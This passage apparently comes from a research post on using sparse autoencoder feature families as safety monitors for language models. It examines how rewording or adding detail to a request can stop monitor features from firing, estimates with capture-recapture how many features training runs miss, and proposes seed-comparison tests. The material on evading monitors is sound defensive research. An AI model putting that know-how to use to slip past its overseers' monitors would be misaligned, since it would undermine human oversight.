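$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

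If 50 features fire on "shovel" and 15 of them are silent on the same word in "yellow shovel", the loss is 30%.

When an adjective is added to "shovel", as in "yellow shovel", the original features should mostly keep firing while others start, because the phrase still describes a shovel. Sufficiently wide SAEs roughly followed this pattern in a toy model with known features. In real models, 20–60% of the original features typically stopped firing, and the share grew with each added adjective. Absorption could explain some of this, but Matryoshka SAEs, which have less absorption, showed similar trends.

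When a monitor's family of features is fixed, features that start firing after a rewording help only if they already belong to the family. Suppose each member that fires on a plain request has a 40% chance of not firing when someone adds detail. If only one member fired on the plain request, the monitor misses the detailed version 40% of the time. If three fired and they stop firing independently, it misses the detailed version $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ of the time. If the same detail stops all three from firing together, the miss rate is still 40%.

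Members that fire on the same instances look redundant in an ordinary test, but they can protect the monitor against rewording if the same changes don't stop them all from firing. A developer who removes every overlapping member to reduce false alarms may lose this protection without seeing measured coverage drop.

A safety family could lose a smaller share of its features than 20–60%. That range covers every feature active on the noun, including many with no clear connection to its meaning, and the lost features had slightly lower label scores than the ones that stayed active. The study also measured features only at the noun, so a monitor that takes the highest value over a whole message might still detect a lost feature elsewhere in the message. With one adjective, about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, so reading several layers might recover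 some of them.

Bolik and colleagues did not test paraphrases or harmful requests. A developer could run such a test by taking requests that set off the alarm, rewording them or adding detail, and counting how many still set it off.

### Estimating how many members both runs missed

Two training runs seem to offer a way to estimate how many members are missing. Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

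Suppose one run yields a family of 40 features, a second run yields 30, and 20 of them match. The second run found 20 of the first run's 40 members, or half. If it finds half of all members, its 30 must be half the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together the runs found $40 + 30 - 20 = 50$ different members, so the estimate suggests that 10 are missing.

The calculation assumes that the second run is equally likely to find a member whether or not the first run found it. This fails if the concept has 100 members, of which 60 are common and 40 are so rare that neither run learns them. If the first run finds two-thirds of the common members and the second independently finds half, the expected counts are again 40, 30 and 20. The estimate is again 60, and it would still be 60 if there were 400 rare members instead of 40.

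The estimate can also be too low when every member has some chance of appearing. Suppose there are 20 common members that both runs always find and 100 rare ones, each with a 20% chance of appearing in the first run and a 10% chance in the second. On average, the first run finds 40 members and the second finds 30, with 22 in common, which gives an estimate of about 55 when the true total is 120.

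We can check this method against the nine SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160m. Two runs shared 42% of their features, which the formula converts to a total of about 78,000 features. But about 35% of each run's features, or roughly 11,500, were missing from all eight other runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each run, only about 1.3% would be missing. Over nine runs, about 103,000 features appeared only once, which is more than the formula's total.

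However, some of those features may be different versions of the same thing, which makes it hard to decide what counts as a match. Suppose one run has a single feature for weapons, and another splits it into guns, explosives and poisons. One-to-one matching can pair the broad feature with only one of the three. If the narrow directions differ enough from one another, none of them will match the broad feature at a threshold of 0.7. The two runs would then seem to have found four different members, although they may catch the same requests.

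The estimate is sensitive to such decisions. It falls to 48 with 25 matches instead of 20, and rises to 80 with 15. Shared blind spots make it too low, splitting can make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A larger dictionary might also divide the same concept into more features, so there may be no fixed number of members to estimate.

### Different features with the same coverage

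Low agreement between runs might not matter much for monitoring. Two SAEs might split a concept into different features that still cover all of it, especially if the concept varies continuously. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that broad groups of related features may be more consistent across seeds than single features are.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide some support for this. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared from one run to the next, but the space they spanned was similar in every run. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 true features lay in a single plane. Different runs learned different directions within that plane, so single features seldom matched. If families behave this way, a monitor that uses projection onto the members' span should survive retraining better than one that depends on particular features firing.

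But by their measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupied about 60% of the activation's 768 dimensions, whereas a family of 20 features can span at most 20. The stability of such a large space doesn't guarantee that the space spanned by one small family is stable.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, offer more direct evidence about detection. They compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% matched after 50 million. Yet probes using a single feature were about as accurate regardless of the amount of training data. Different features can therefore be equally accurate on average, but they may miss different texts.

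A direct test would train several SAEs that differ only in their seed and build a family from each by the same procedure. The developer would set each monitor to the same false-alarm rate, run them all on the same new instances, including kinds held out from selection, and record which instances each family misses. Suppose two families each catch 90 of 100 instances:

| Instances that both families miss | Instances that at least one catches | What it would mean |
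|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | The families differ in membership but have the same coverage |
| 1 | 99 | The misses overlap about as often as chance predicts |
| 0 | 100 | Each family catches everything the other misses |

The first row would support the idea that runs divide a concept differently but cover it equally well. It would also mean that retraining can't reveal the gaps, because both families have the same ones. In the other two rows, a single family depends heavily on its seed. Combining the two families would improve coverage, but the combined monitor would need its own check for false alarms.

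The developer would also need a control, because choosing features from a limited set of labelled texts is noisy. Building two families from the same SAE with different samples of labelled texts would show how much the misses vary without retraining. A difference between seeds would be evidence against the SAE only if it were larger than that variation.
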